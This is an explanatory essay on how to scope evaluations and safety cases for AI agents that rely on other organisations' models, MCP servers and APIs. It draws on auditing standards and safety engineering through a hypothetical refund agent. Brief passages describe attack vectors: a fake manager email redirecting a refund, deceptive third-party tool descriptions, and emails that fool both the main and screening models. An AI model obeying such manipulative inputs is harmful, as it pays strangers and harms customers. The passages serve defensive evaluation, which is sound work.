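# Where to draw the system boundary when evaluating AI agents that depend on other organisations' models and tools

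## What is a system boundary, and which parts of an agent belong to other organisations?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle payments, but few build every part themselves. The language model usually comes from another company over the internet, and the data and services such as payments may too. Anyone testing such an agent has to decide where to draw the system boundary, which is the line between what an evaluation or safety case examines and what it assumes or leaves out.

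Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as a test in which an AI system is given an input and grading logic is applied to its output. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Evaluations supply much of that evidence, so if testers leave out part of the system, the safety case tends to omit it too, unless somebody notices the gap and fills it another way.

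### How the parts fit together

An agent is built around a model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of data and that, in most agents, produces text in response to text. A model cannot look up an order or send money on its own, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and rules, and carries out its actions. A tool is a single function that the harness makes available, such as a search for a customer's orders. The model outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Many tools do little more than call an API (application programming interface), a documented way for one piece of software to send requests to another.

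An agent's behaviour depends on the combination of its model, harness, tools and surroundings. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists these four components and warns that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model vulnerable. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI), gives an example of how the same weakness can lead to different failures. A model makes up a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot makes up a refund policy, and an agent can process the wrong refund.

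Developers used to write separate connecting code for each outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and later gave to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, replaces that code with one shared format. Somebody publishes an MCP server, which wraps a service and lists the tools it offers, and the agent's harness connects to the server to use them. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

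A dependency is a model, API or tool that an agent needs and that another organisation, the supplier, runs or maintains. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) treats MCP servers as dependencies that differ from ordinary code libraries. A package manager tracks the libraries a program needs, but MCP has none. A programmer also writes the line that calls a library, whereas by default the model's output determines which MCP tool runs and when. Of the 1,723 applications collected from GitHub, 90.8% log at least part of this activity, but only 37.2% stop for a person's approval before a tool runs. An AI model did most of the labelling, and the sample leaves out products with private code, so the percentages may not apply to agents that companies sell.

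### The refund agent

A hypothetical refund agent reads customers' emails to an online shop and issues refunds. Its maker owns the harness, the prompts and a rule that a person must approve refunds above $200. Other organisations run the rest: the main model, a translation model, an MCP server for the shop's order database, a payment API and a model that screens proposed refunds.

Suppose a customer writes in Portuguese to ask for $140 back on a broken lamp. The harness sends the email to the translation model and passes the English text to the main model, which outputs a request for an order lookup from the MCP server. When the record comes back, the main model outputs a proposed refund. The screening model returns a verdict on the proposal, and the harness compares the amount with the $200 limit. Because $140 is under the limit, no person reviews the refund, and the harness calls the payment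 API to issue it. By then, five outside organisations have handled some part of the request, and the maker's own code has decided little beyond whether the amount is over the limit.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The refund agent's hazards are a refund paid to the wrong person and a leak of customer data. A mistranslated order number or a wrong record from the order server could cause the wrong payment. A leak could start at any supplier that receives customer data.

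Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and risks, has entries close to both hazards. Google holds the companies that use a model responsible for mitigating "rogue actions", which include accidents such as emailing the wrong Mike. It holds both those companies and the model's creators responsible for mitigating disclosure of sensitive data. Neither entry makes tool suppliers responsible, though Google warns elsewhere on the map about deceptive descriptions on third-party tools. It also warns that auxiliary models such as safety classifiers have their own weaknesses, which would apply to the refund agent's screening model.

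The table below assumes ordinary commercial terms, under which the maker buys access to a service and gets no right to look inside it.

| Part | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who sees it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and prompts | Maker | Maker | Maker, in its own logs |
| $200 approval rule | Maker | Maker | Maker, if it compares payments with approvals |
| Main model | Supplier; the maker sees only inputs and outputs | Supplier; the maker can choose among the versions on offer | Maker sees a bad output but not its cause; supplier sees separate requests |
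| Translation model | Supplier; the maker sees only inputs and outputs | Supplier | Often only the customer, since the maker's staff may not read the language |
| MCP server for the order database | Supplier; the maker sees tool descriptions and the records that come back | Supplier | The shop or a customer, once a wrong record has had an effect |
| Payment API | Supplier; the maker sees documentation and confirmations | Supplier | The customer who gets no money; to the supplier, a payment to the wrong person can look normal |
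| Screening model | Supplier; the maker sees only verdicts | Supplier; the maker decides what follows from a verdict | Maker, if it reviews blocked refunds; for a bad refund that passes, perhaps nobody until a complaint arrives |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports the entry for the main model's supplier. It studied 998,481 tool calls from customers who use Anthropic's models through an API. The researchers had to analyse each call in isolation because Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session. They could not tell whether the financial trades that Anthropic's model ordered went through, and they could not see any later human review. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, they could follow whole sessions. The supplier of the refund agent's main model would probably have the same limited view that Anthropic has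 of its API customers. It would process the request for a $140 refund without being able to tell whether the payment was real or whether it reached the right customer.

Operators of MCP servers may also have a fragmented view of an agent's work. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, so each order lookup arrives as a separate request unless the developer adds a way to link the requests.

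The maker sees more of the whole run than anyone else, but it depends on suppliers' descriptions of their own parts. For example, an MCP server can label a tool as read-only or destructive. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, these labels are hints, which an agent's software must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maker therefore still has to decide which servers to trust.

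Filling in such a table would take more than a list of suppliers. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs, calls for an inventory that also records which agents can call which tools, which tools reach which resources, and which guards protect high-impact actions. For the refund agent, such an inventory would show that the screening model stands between the main model and the payment API, but that there is no such guard between the order server and the main model.

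### Where the line can run

Safety engineers routinely draw boundaries of this kind. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, notes in a glossary that a boundary need not match any physical or software division and "may only indicate a division of responsibility". The glossary quotes the *STPA Handbook* (2018) by Leveson and Thomas, a guide to a hazard analysis method, which recommends focusing on the parts over which the system's designers have some control.

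How much control counts as "some" is unclear. The refund agent's maker cannot alter the main model, but it can pick a version, rewrite the prompt or change supplier. It cannot alter the payment API either, but it controls when the harness calls the API. A strict reading of the advice would put only the harness, the prompts and the approval rule inside the system boundary, while a loose reading would include nearly everything.

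The engineering text *Setting a Safety Boundary* defines the boundary by what the safety analysis will cover rather than by control. The boundary contains all the processes, products and people in the analysis, and the engineers should get the customer's agreement to it. The person who approves large refunds is part of how the refund agent works, but a test that runs only the software would leave that person out.

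Boundaries also appear without anyone choosing them. Anthropic's convention, one of several among evaluators, is that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. Anthropic also separates what an agent reports from what happened. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The distinction is sensible, and applying it to the refund agent means checking outside the maker's own systems, because a supplier holds the payment record.

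The same guide sketches a test for a support agent that handles a refund. Its graders check that the agent called an identity-check tool, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. They also check that the ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A model grades the agent's tone and explanations. No grader checks that the money went to the account of the customer who asked for it. Anthropic presents the sketch as an illustration of grader types, so this omission is not a flaw. But a maker who copied the sketch would leave refunds to the wrong person largely outside the system boundary without having decided to.

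### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) gives a picture of how common divided ownership is and how much companies disclose about testing. It documents 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates: 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms for business workflows. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make changes through tools and handle general tasks off the shelf. It also needed wide public interest or a prominent developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public material, without running any tests. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

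Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and 20 support MCP. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four agents. These cards are published safety reports that cover the agent and not just the model inside it. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies implies two, but its findings and the AI Agent Index website both give four.) The researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and no internal safety results for 25. Nine agents have reported capability benchmark scores.

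Staufer and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of evaluating agents to divided control. An agent's risks depend on the tools it can reach and the freedom it has in a particular deployment. A company that supplies only the model lacks that information, while the company that deploys the agent has it but cannot inspect the model. The researchers compare three products. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and can see the context in which it runs. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has direct access to the place where the agent acts. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses configure their own agents, runs on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the design to customers, so neither HubSpot nor its customers fully control or see what the other contributes. All three companies have limited control over what happens when the agent uses an outside tool. The researchers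 argue that regulators and buyers who read only the model's documentation may therefore get false assurance, and that no single organisation is clearly responsible for the whole system.

They acknowledge that relying on so few models lets evaluators concentrate on those models. This helps with evaluating the refund agent's main model, but not its order server or payment API.

All four agent-specific system cards come from companies that run their own models, which is what one would expect if divided control gets in the way of testing. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also rich and closely watched, and either fact could account for the extra reporting. The Index does not have the data to separate these causes. It also cannot show how much testing companies do, because it relies on public information, and a company with a blank field may have run tests without publishing them. The Index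 describes the market as of 31 December 2025 and excludes agents built for a single domain, so it has no figures for products like the refund agent.

### Too narrow or too wide

A narrow boundary around the refund agent can miss risks, while a wide one may be impossible to test. Suppose the maker includes only the parts it owns, and the harness, the prompts and the approval rule all pass tests on prepared inputs. A month later, the order server returns the record of another customer with the same surname, and $140 goes to a stranger, even though every part the maker tested worked as designed.

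If the maker puts all five suppliers inside the system boundary, it needs access that ordinary terms do not oblige any of them to give, and the suppliers may have suppliers of their own. It also has to test refunds without moving real money. Singapore AISI asks evaluators to reproduce an agent's tools and servers faithfully and to keep tests from affecting live services. With a payment API, it is hard to do both. Financial auditors face a similar choice when a company outsources part of its work. They can leave the supplier's controls unexamined (the carve-out method) or examine them in the same report (the inclusive method).

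## How do auditors report on a supplier's part of a service?

When a company outsources its payroll, its auditor does not see the work that produces the wage figures in its accounts. If the payroll firm rents its computers from another supplier, the auditor also depends on that supplier, which probably has no contract with the company being audited.

The payroll firm hires its own auditor to examine its controls once, and gives the report to all its customers so that each customer's auditor doesn't have to visit. A control is a procedure or automatic check meant to prevent or catch a problem, such as a rule that a second person approves large payments. Auditors call the payroll firm a service organisation and the computer company a subservice organisation. The computer company is a supplier in the same sense as the organisations that provide the refund agent's models and tools.

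Auditors in many countries used to write these reports under an American standard, SAS 70, because no international one existed. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) began work on one in 2006 and approved it in 2009 as ISAE 3402. The first reason for the project given in the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2009) is the growing use of service organisations and their increasingly complex relationships with customers. ISAE 3402 covers only controls likely to matter to customers' financial reporting. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has a similar report, SOC 1 (System and Organization Controls), and a separate one, SOC 2, for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

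The refund agent fits this pattern if its maker sells it to the shop. The maker is then the service organisation, the five suppliers are subservice organisations, and the shop's auditor wants to know whether the refunds in the shop's accounts are genuine. Payments to the wrong person could fall under SOC 1, since refunds go through the accounts, while a leak of customer data would fall under SOC 2.

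### The carve-out and inclusive methods

A report starts from the company's description of its service, its control objectives and the controls that serve them. A control objective is the aim of a control, for example that refunds go only to customers who are owed them. ISAE 3402, in the IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022), lets the company choose between two methods for dealing with each supplier. Under the carve-out method, the description gives the nature of the supplier's services but leaves out the supplier's control objectives and controls, and the auditor does not examine them. Under the inclusive method, the description includes the supplier's relevant control objectives and controls, and the auditor examines them. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, uses the same definitions.

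The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its *AI 18* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation") illustrates each method with sample reports for the invented Example Trust Company, which relies on an outside firm for all its computer processing.

With a carve-out, Example Trust describes what the processing firm does in enough detail for a customer's auditor to see why that work matters. It also states that the description leaves out the firm's objectives and controls. Example Trust's auditor tests Example Trust's own controls and gives an opinion on those alone. In the scope paragraph of the report, the auditor briefly describes the processing firm's role and states that the examination "did not extend to controls of the computer processing service organization".

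Under the carve-out method in ISAE 3402, the description and the auditor's work must still cover the company's own controls for monitoring the supplier, which may include reading an audit report on the supplier. The boundary therefore excludes the supplier's controls but includes the company's supervision of the supplier. The PCAOB's definition has no such clause. A maker who followed ISAE 3402 could carve out the order server, but the auditor would still examine how the maker checks that the server is returning the right records.

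The customer's auditor handles the rest under a different standard, ISA 402. Its New Zealand version is the External Reporting Board (XRB) standard *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organisation* (2011). If a report excludes a supplier whose services matter to the customer's accounts, the customer's auditor must apply the whole standard to that supplier as well. This can mean requesting information through the company or the customer, visiting the supplier, or having another auditor do the work. An auditor who still cannot get enough evidence must modify the opinion on the customer's accounts.

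With the inclusive method, Example Trust and the processing firm prepare the description together and mark which controls belong to each. The auditor then gathers evidence about both. According to the PCAOB, this may mean working at the processing firm or testing Example Trust's controls over the firm's activities. The opinion names both organisations and covers both sets of controls. The customer's auditor still has to check the customer's own controls and whether the report covers a suitable period.

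The methods also differ in the objectives the company commits to. Under the inclusive method, the PCAOB expects the objectives to include everything a customer's auditor would expect of the two organisations together. Under a carve-out, they include only what the company's own controls are meant to achieve. The maker of the refund agent could therefore replace "refunds go to the right customer" with "the harness sends the payment API the account number it received from the order server". A report with the second objective could be accurate and favourable even if refunds regularly went to the wrong people.

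The company's auditor does not fully guard against this. Some people who commented on the draft of ISAE 3402 asked for more certainty that the listed objectives were complete. The IAASB replied that the auditor ordinarily cannot judge what each customer needs. Customers and their auditors have to do that. The *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* by CBIZ, an American accounting and consulting group, covers 193 reports, and the SOC 1 reports among them had anywhere from 3 to 65 objectives. CBIZ advises readers to question a report with four or fewer. Deloitte (2025) recommends that customers confirm that a report covers the services, locations and system components they use.

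### The duty to disclose a supplier

Under either method, a company must tell customers in its description that it uses a significant supplier and summarise what the supplier does, though the PCAOB does not ordinarily require the company to name it. If the company does not disclose a supplier whose work is significant, the auditor may need to give a qualified or an adverse opinion on the description. A qualified opinion means the auditor accepts the description except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means the auditor does not consider it a fair account.

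Some companies disclose more than this minimum. ATPI (2025), a travel company, names Microsoft Azure as its cloud host and TripStax Technologies as its supplier of software and platform services. The minimum would require the refund agent's maker to disclose that an outside model screens refunds, but not which model. The name is very useful to an AI evaluator, who can look up published tests of a named model but not of "a third-party screening service".

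### Complementary controls

A company's controls often work only if another organisation's controls also work. For example, a payroll firm can calculate every wage correctly and still pay someone who left last year if the customer never reported the departure. The IAASB uses the term "complementary user entity controls" for controls that a company, when designing its service, assumes its customers will operate. If an objective depends on these controls, the description must list them next to that objective. The auditor must then state in the report that the examination did not include evaluating them and that the objective can be met only if they work.

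American practice extends the idea to suppliers. The accounting firm Schneider Downs defines complementary subservice organisation controls as controls at a carved-out supplier that the company needs, together with its own, to meet an objective. The firm's *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* states that a carve-out description must include the types of control expected at the supplier. ATPI's report refers to such controls at both Azure and TripStax.

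The average SOC 1 report in the CBIZ sample listed 70 of the company's own controls and about 25 more that the company assumed were in place elsewhere, roughly 15 at customers and 11 at suppliers. One report listed 90 assumed controls at suppliers alone. A company that has thought hard about its suppliers will probably write down more of these controls, so a long list is not necessarily a bad sign. CBIZ is more suspicious of reports that list none.

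If the customer's auditor relies on a report as evidence that the supplier's controls work, the XRB standard requires that auditor to find out which of the listed customer controls are relevant, whether the customer has them, and whether they work. For example, if the refund agent's maker assumes that the shop removes former employees from the list of people who can approve large refunds, the shop's auditor would have to check that list.

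### Type 1 and type 2 reports

Reports also differ in how much time they cover. In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, and lists the tests and their results. The IAASB ordinarily expects that period to be at least six months.

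Suppose the rule is that a person must approve refunds above $200. For a type 1 report, the auditor would confirm that the rule was in place on a given date, such as 30 June, and that it would stop an unapproved $250 refund. For a type 2 report, the auditor would sample refunds above $200 from the previous six months and check that each was approved. If two approvals were missing, the auditor would have to report the sample size and the nature of the lapses, even if the auditor thought the objective was met overall. The IAASB requires this because a lapse that looks minor to the company's auditor may matter a lot to a particular customer.

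KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) covers more than 400 reports that the firm's UK practice issued between 2021 and 2023. Of the type 1 reports, 41% had no exceptions (failed tests), compared with 2% of the type 2 reports. KPMG warns that this does not make the type 1 reports better, because auditors typically test a single instance of each control for them. It also found that 83% of exceptions concerned the operation of a control, which type 1 reports do not cover, and 17% concerned its design or implementation.

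The 2% figure should not be taken as typical of type 2 reports. In the CBIZ sample, 45% of the 193 reports had no exceptions. Only about ten of the 193 were type 1, so even if none of those had exceptions, about two-fifths of the type 2 reports had none either. The firms may count exceptions differently, or KPMG's clients may differ from the mostly American companies in the CBIZ sample. It is still reasonable to expect testing over months to find failures that a one-day check would miss, but these two studies are not enough to estimate the difference.

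### A chain in which nobody tests the control

Suppose the operator of the refund agent's order server rents its database from a hosting company. All three organisations have type 2 reports that use the carve-out method and contain favourable opinions. The control that matters checks that the record returned belongs to the customer who wrote in.

| Report | What its auditor tested | Who, according to the report, matches records to customers |
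|---|---|---|
| Maker's | Harness, prompts, approval rule, monitoring of suppliers | The order server's operator |
| Order server operator's | Staff access, software changes, uptime | The hosting company, through the search function of its database |
| Hosting company's | Building security, backups, staff access | The hosting company's customers, who must check search results before they use them |

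Each report is accurate and lists its assumptions properly, but no auditor has tested the check, and it may not exist. If a mix-up of surnames sends the $140 refund to a stranger, all three companies can cite a favourable report.

The standards contain a remedy. AUASB notes that the maker's auditor is also the auditor of one of the operator's customers, so the duty to follow up assumptions applies at every link in the chain. The maker's auditor should read the operator's report, see that the operator relies on the hosting company and ask for that company's report too. The hosting company's report would show that responsibility has come back up the chain.

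The remedy depends on somebody reading all three reports closely, and often nobody reads SOC 2 reports that way. CBIZ observes that IT staff are often the only people who review them, and that they tend to focus on the overall opinion and any exceptions. All three opinions are favourable here, so such a review would miss the problem. The maker's monitoring might miss it too, since a maker can satisfy a rule that it review its suppliers' reports by collecting them once a year and filing them.

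### Why the inclusive method is rare

An inclusive report would close this gap, because one auditor would follow the check through all three companies. But the auditor works for the maker. The PCAOB points out that the supplier is generally not the client, so the auditor has to find out in advance whether the supplier will provide evidence and sign a letter of representations. This letter confirms, among other things, that the organisation signing it has given the auditor all the relevant information it agreed to provide. Under ISAE 3402, an auditor who cannot get that confirmation has to disclaim an opinion, which means giving none. With the inclusive method, the standard's requirements also apply to the supplier's services.

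The IAASB considers the inclusive method generally feasible only if the two organisations are related or their contract provides for it. It lets a company change from the inclusive method to a carve-out partway through an examination if it cannot arrange access to the supplier. But it does not let a company drop an objective because the auditor's opinion on it would probably be bad. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a supplier with weak controls has a good reason to refuse access.

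A consultation on the draft of ISAE 3402 suggests why suppliers might refuse. The IAASB sent the draft to 37 service organisations and asked about a rule that they make a formal written statement about their own controls. Only five replied, and three of them opposed the rule. Their objections included extra cost and a suspicion that auditors were trying to shift liability onto them. The IAASB kept the rule. Five replies are thin evidence, but suppliers seem likely to object more strongly when the statement goes into another company's report and brings them no new customers.

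The CBIZ study shows how rarely companies use the inclusive method. About 90% of the 193 reports involved suppliers, with an average of nearly three per report. Of the reports with suppliers, 96% used the carve-out method for all of them and 4% (about seven reports) combined the two methods. No report used the inclusive method alone. In all the combined reports, the organisations were parent and child companies, which is the first of the IAASB's two conditions. The year before, CBIZ's *2023 SOC Benchmark Study* (2023) found 95% carve-outs among 154 reports. CBIZ thinks it unrealistic to expect a supplier of Amazon's size to take part in every client's audit. Both samples come from a single firm, which does not explain how it chose the reports, but a better sample would be unlikely to reverse such lopsided proportions.

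Most makers of AI agents are in much the same position, as small customers of a few large model companies. The refund agent's maker has no more influence over the supplier of its main model than a payroll firm has over Amazon. It may have more influence over the order server's operator, because a single maker could account for a large share of that operator's business.

### An examination that puts all controls on management

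In the AICPA's cybersecurity risk management examination, the description has to address every control in the company's cybersecurity programme, including those that outside organisations perform. Management is responsible for all of these controls. The AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* contrasts this with SOC 2, where management may choose to include suppliers' controls in the description or leave them out.

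The difference in audience may explain the stricter rule. A SOC 2 report is for readers who already understand the system and how it interacts with suppliers, and who can follow up on what the report leaves out. The cybersecurity report is suitable for anyone, including analysts and investors, who have no practical way to approach a supplier.

Making management responsible does not give it access to the supplier, though. The maker of the refund agent would still need a contract, an audit report or its own check to learn how the translation company protects customers' emails. After a carve-out, the customer's auditor has to deal with any missing evidence, and may never do so. In the cybersecurity examination, the company itself has to deal with it in order to describe its own programme. The examination covers only cybersecurity, so it would deal with a leak of customer data, but probably not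 with a refund sent to the wrong person because surnames were accidentally mixed up.

### Two scope statements for the refund agent

Under the carve-out method, an auditor of the refund agent might write:

> We examined the maker's controls over refunds from 1 January to 30 June 2026, including its monitoring of suppliers. Other organisations run the main model, the translation model, the order server, the payment API and the screening model. The maker's description leaves out their controls, and we did not examine them. In our opinion, the maker's own controls worked effectively. Refunds will go to the right customer only if the order server's operator also returns the right record and the payment company pays the account that the maker names.

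Under the inclusive method, the statement might be:

> We examined controls over refunds from 1 January to 30 June 2026 at the maker and at the five organisations that run the main model, the translation model, the order server, the payment API and the screening model. All six confirmed their parts of the description in writing and let us test their controls. In our opinion, these controls together gave reasonable assurance that refunds went to the right customer. We did not examine the shop's controls, such as how it keeps customers' details up to date.

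A reader of the carve-out statement can conclude that the approval rule and the maker's other controls worked for six months. The reader also learns that a refund could still go to a stranger and which two suppliers to ask about it, but not whether either supplier has the necessary control. If the shop's manager stops reading at "worked effectively", the statement does harm, because the manager misses the sentence that matters most to the shop.

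The inclusive statement supports a much stronger conclusion, that somebody tested the matching of records to customers where it happens. "Reasonable assurance" is a high level of confidence but allows for some errors, so the statement does not guarantee that any single refund is correct. It also does not cover July, when a supplier may change its part. Neither statement covers leaks of customer data. The auditor in the second case went into all six organisations but looked only at refunds, so "inclusive" does not mean that the report covers every hazard.

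### Where the analogy weakens

An auditor tests whether controls meet stated objectives. An AI evaluator also tests behaviour, including behaviour that no stated objective covers. For example, an evaluator might send the refund agent a fake email from a shop manager asking for a customer's refund to be paid to a new account, and see what the main model does. An auditor who sampled six months of refunds would find this problem only if somebody had already tried the trick.

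Auditors also rely on ordinary software behaving the same way each time. For this reason, the IAASB accepts that evidence of an automated control's design and implementation may also serve as evidence that it worked, depending on other controls such as those over changes to the program. This reasoning holds for the $200 rule, since code that stops one $250 refund will stop the next. However, the screening model, though also automated, may block a fraudulent request but approve the same request in slightly different words. One successful test of the model is therefore weak evidence about the next request, and evaluators need many varied tests where an auditor of ordinary software might need only a few.

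Evaluators do have an advantage over auditors, who need a supplier's cooperation to examine its controls. The maker can send the main model thousands of test emails through the API it already pays for, and so get direct evidence about the supplier's part without an inclusive report. These tests do not show how the supplier decides to change the model, or which of its employees can read customers' emails. A scope statement for an agent should therefore record separately, for each supplier, whether testers tested the behaviour of its part and whether anyone examined the controls behind it.

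## How do safety engineers argue about components they did not build?

A safety case has to reach a conclusion about the whole product, so a safety engineer cannot leave out a supplier as easily as an auditor, who can still give a favourable opinion on the rest. If a car's brakes depend on a bought-in chip, the safety case for the brakes must include some argument about the chip, even if the car maker has never seen its design.

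Safety engineers have several ways to argue about components they did not build, and these differ mostly in how much they require from the supplier. Modular safety cases and the car industry's "safety element out of context" require the supplier to write down its assumptions. The medical-device rules for software of unknown provenance require nothing from the supplier. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers start from the harm and work back to whoever could cause it.

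### Modular safety cases

In a modular safety case, engineers split the argument into modules that different organisations can write and maintain. Each module guarantees a property of one part if certain assumptions hold, and another module must show that they do. An assumption of use is a condition that must hold wherever somebody uses the part. If it fails, the part's safety argument no longer applies.

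Engineers at the University of York developed much of the method around 2001, thinking of aircraft in which one shared computer runs programs from several suppliers. Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language for safety cases, has a symbol for a claim that one module relies on and another supports.

For the refund agent, the payment company's module might guarantee that the API pays the stated amount to the stated account exactly once for every refund request it accepts. The table pairs the assumptions behind that guarantee with what the maker's module would have to show.

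| Assumption in the payment company's module | What the maker's module must show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to the customer who is owed the refund | The harness copies the account from the order record, and the record belongs to the customer who wrote in | Tests of the harness; for the record, a further module from the order server's operator |
| Each refund has its own reference number, and a repeated request reuses it | The harness creates the number before its first attempt and keeps it | Tests that cut the connection halfway through a payment |
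| Only the harness can use the maker's access key | Neither the main model nor unauthorised staff can read the key | Inspection of permissions |

Suppose the API pays the $140 for the broken lamp, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the harness tries again with a new reference number, the API receives a second valid request and pays another $140. The payment company has kept its guarantee. The error is in the maker's module, and testing that module with a dropped connection would reveal it.

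The supplier therefore has to state a guarantee, support it with evidence and list its assumptions. The integrator, which builds the supplier's part into a larger product, has to show that each assumption holds or find another module that shows it. A carve-out report also lists assumptions, as complementary controls, but leaves readers to follow them up. In a modular safety case, an unsupported assumption leaves the argument visibly unfinished. If the order server's operator supplies no module, the maker cannot claim that refunds reach the right customer unless it finds other support for the first row.

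The maker relies on the payment company's argument, whereas an auditor using the inclusive method would examine the company's controls directly. The argument is only as good as the evidence behind it, and the diagram alone doesn't show how good that evidence is, because a sentence from a sales brochure would fit into the same box.

Splitting the argument also works only if the stated assumptions capture every important interaction between the parts. Leveson and Thomas list conditions under which engineers can analyse parts separately and then combine the results. For example, each part has to behave the same way in the whole system as it does alone, and there can be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. The payment API probably comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but the main model does not, because its output depends on whatever text the harness gives it, including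 text from the translation model and the order server.

### The safety element out of context

A chip company may finish a motor-control chip before any of its customers has designed the car that will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context", meaning a safety-related element that its supplier develops without a particular vehicle system in mind.

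When a supplier has no customer requirements to work from, it writes down its assumptions about the safety requirements a future customer is likely to have and about the design around the part. It then develops the part against those assumptions and passes them on to the customer, usually in a safety manual.

Suppose the chip can detect an error in its own memory and raise a warning signal. The supplier might assume that something outside the chip will then cut power to the motor within ten milliseconds. The car maker cannot rely on the chip's certificate alone and must check whether its own design does this. If the design takes fifty milliseconds, the car maker can speed it up, have the supplier change the chip, or show that the slower reaction is still safe.

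The ISO 26262 approach resembles a carve-out audit in which the supplier has its own favourable report. Someone has examined the supplier's part, but separately from the finished product. Under ISO 26262, the integrator follows up the supplier's assumptions while the design can still be changed, whereas in a carve-out much of that work falls to the customer's auditor after the service is already running. An inclusive report would go further by covering the chip company's and the car maker's work in one examination.

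A language model sold through an API fits the first half of the definition well, because its supplier trains it without knowing whether a given customer will use it to process refunds or write poems. But the supplier would also have to state the safety requirements it developed the model to meet. One requirement might be that the model never outputs an account number that was absent from its input. The supplier could measure how often a model breaks this rule on a set of test inputs, but building a model that never breaks it would be much harder.

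### Software of unknown provenance

Medical devices often contain general-purpose software, such as an ordinary operating system. The standard for medical-device software, IEC 62304, calls this software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of the standard, defines SOUP as existing, generally available software that was not developed for use in the device. The term also covers older software that lacks adequate development records. A manufacturer may not claim that a device's whole software system is SOUP. By analogy, the refund agent's maker could treat the main model as SOUP, but not the whole agent.

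The supplier of SOUP (software of unknown provenance) has no duties under IEC 62304 and may not know that the medical device exists, so the manufacturer does the work. OpenRegulatory's checklist for manufacturers, *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, includes two such tasks for the higher-risk classes of software. The manufacturer must specify what each SOUP item has to do and how well, and what hardware and software the item needs to run.

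According to MedDeviceGuide, the manufacturer has to specify what its own device needs from the software, not just describe the software in general terms, and then check whether any known bugs could affect that use. For the refund agent's translation model, one requirement might be that order numbers and amounts come through unchanged. The agent's maker could check this with a few lines of ordinary code that compare the digits in the Portuguese email with those in the English text.

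The software's safety class determines how strictly the manufacturer must work. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard, bases the class on the worst harm the software could contribute to. Software belongs in class C if it could contribute to an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury, and in class B if the possible injury is less serious. Everything else is class A. Before assigning a class, the manufacturer takes account of controls outside the software, such as hardware, health care procedures or an independent software system. For example, if a mechanical limiter stops an infusion pump from delivering a lethal dose, the pump's software may move to a lower class.

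When choosing a safety class, a manufacturer may not argue that the software rarely fails. The 2006 edition set the probability of failure at 100% where a failure could lead to a hazard, and some readers applied this to every risk estimate. The 2015 wording is "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1". According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, this applies only to the choice of safety class, and manufacturers may use realistic figures elsewhere in the risk analysis. The wording should stand for some time, because the second edition was still in draft in July 2026 after nearly 1,500 comments, and the Johner Institute thought it might not appear until 2029.

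Realistic failure rates are hard to find even for ordinary software. The Johner Institute suggests that manufacturers can assume new software will fail at most once in 100 uses if they follow good practice and their tests run nearly all the relevant code, but it gives no data for that figure. High test coverage also means little for a language model, because almost any request runs the same code. A test suite can cover all of it within minutes without showing how the model will respond to the next email.

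The assumption that a component will certainly fail carries over to language models much better. The refund agent's maker would assume that the main model will sooner or later propose a wrong refund, and would ask what would stop the payment. The approval rule does not stop a $140 refund. The screening model might, but only if it isn't fooled by the same emails as the main model. An email that fools one language model may well fool another, even when different companies run them.

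A carve-out opinion on whether refunds reach the right customer holds only if the supplier's controls work. The SOUP classification instead assumes that the supplier's part will fail. Neither approach requires the access to the supplier that an inclusive report needs, but a manufacturer using the SOUP rule gains nothing from knowing little about the supplier, because it must build protection elsewhere or accept the stricter class.

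### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

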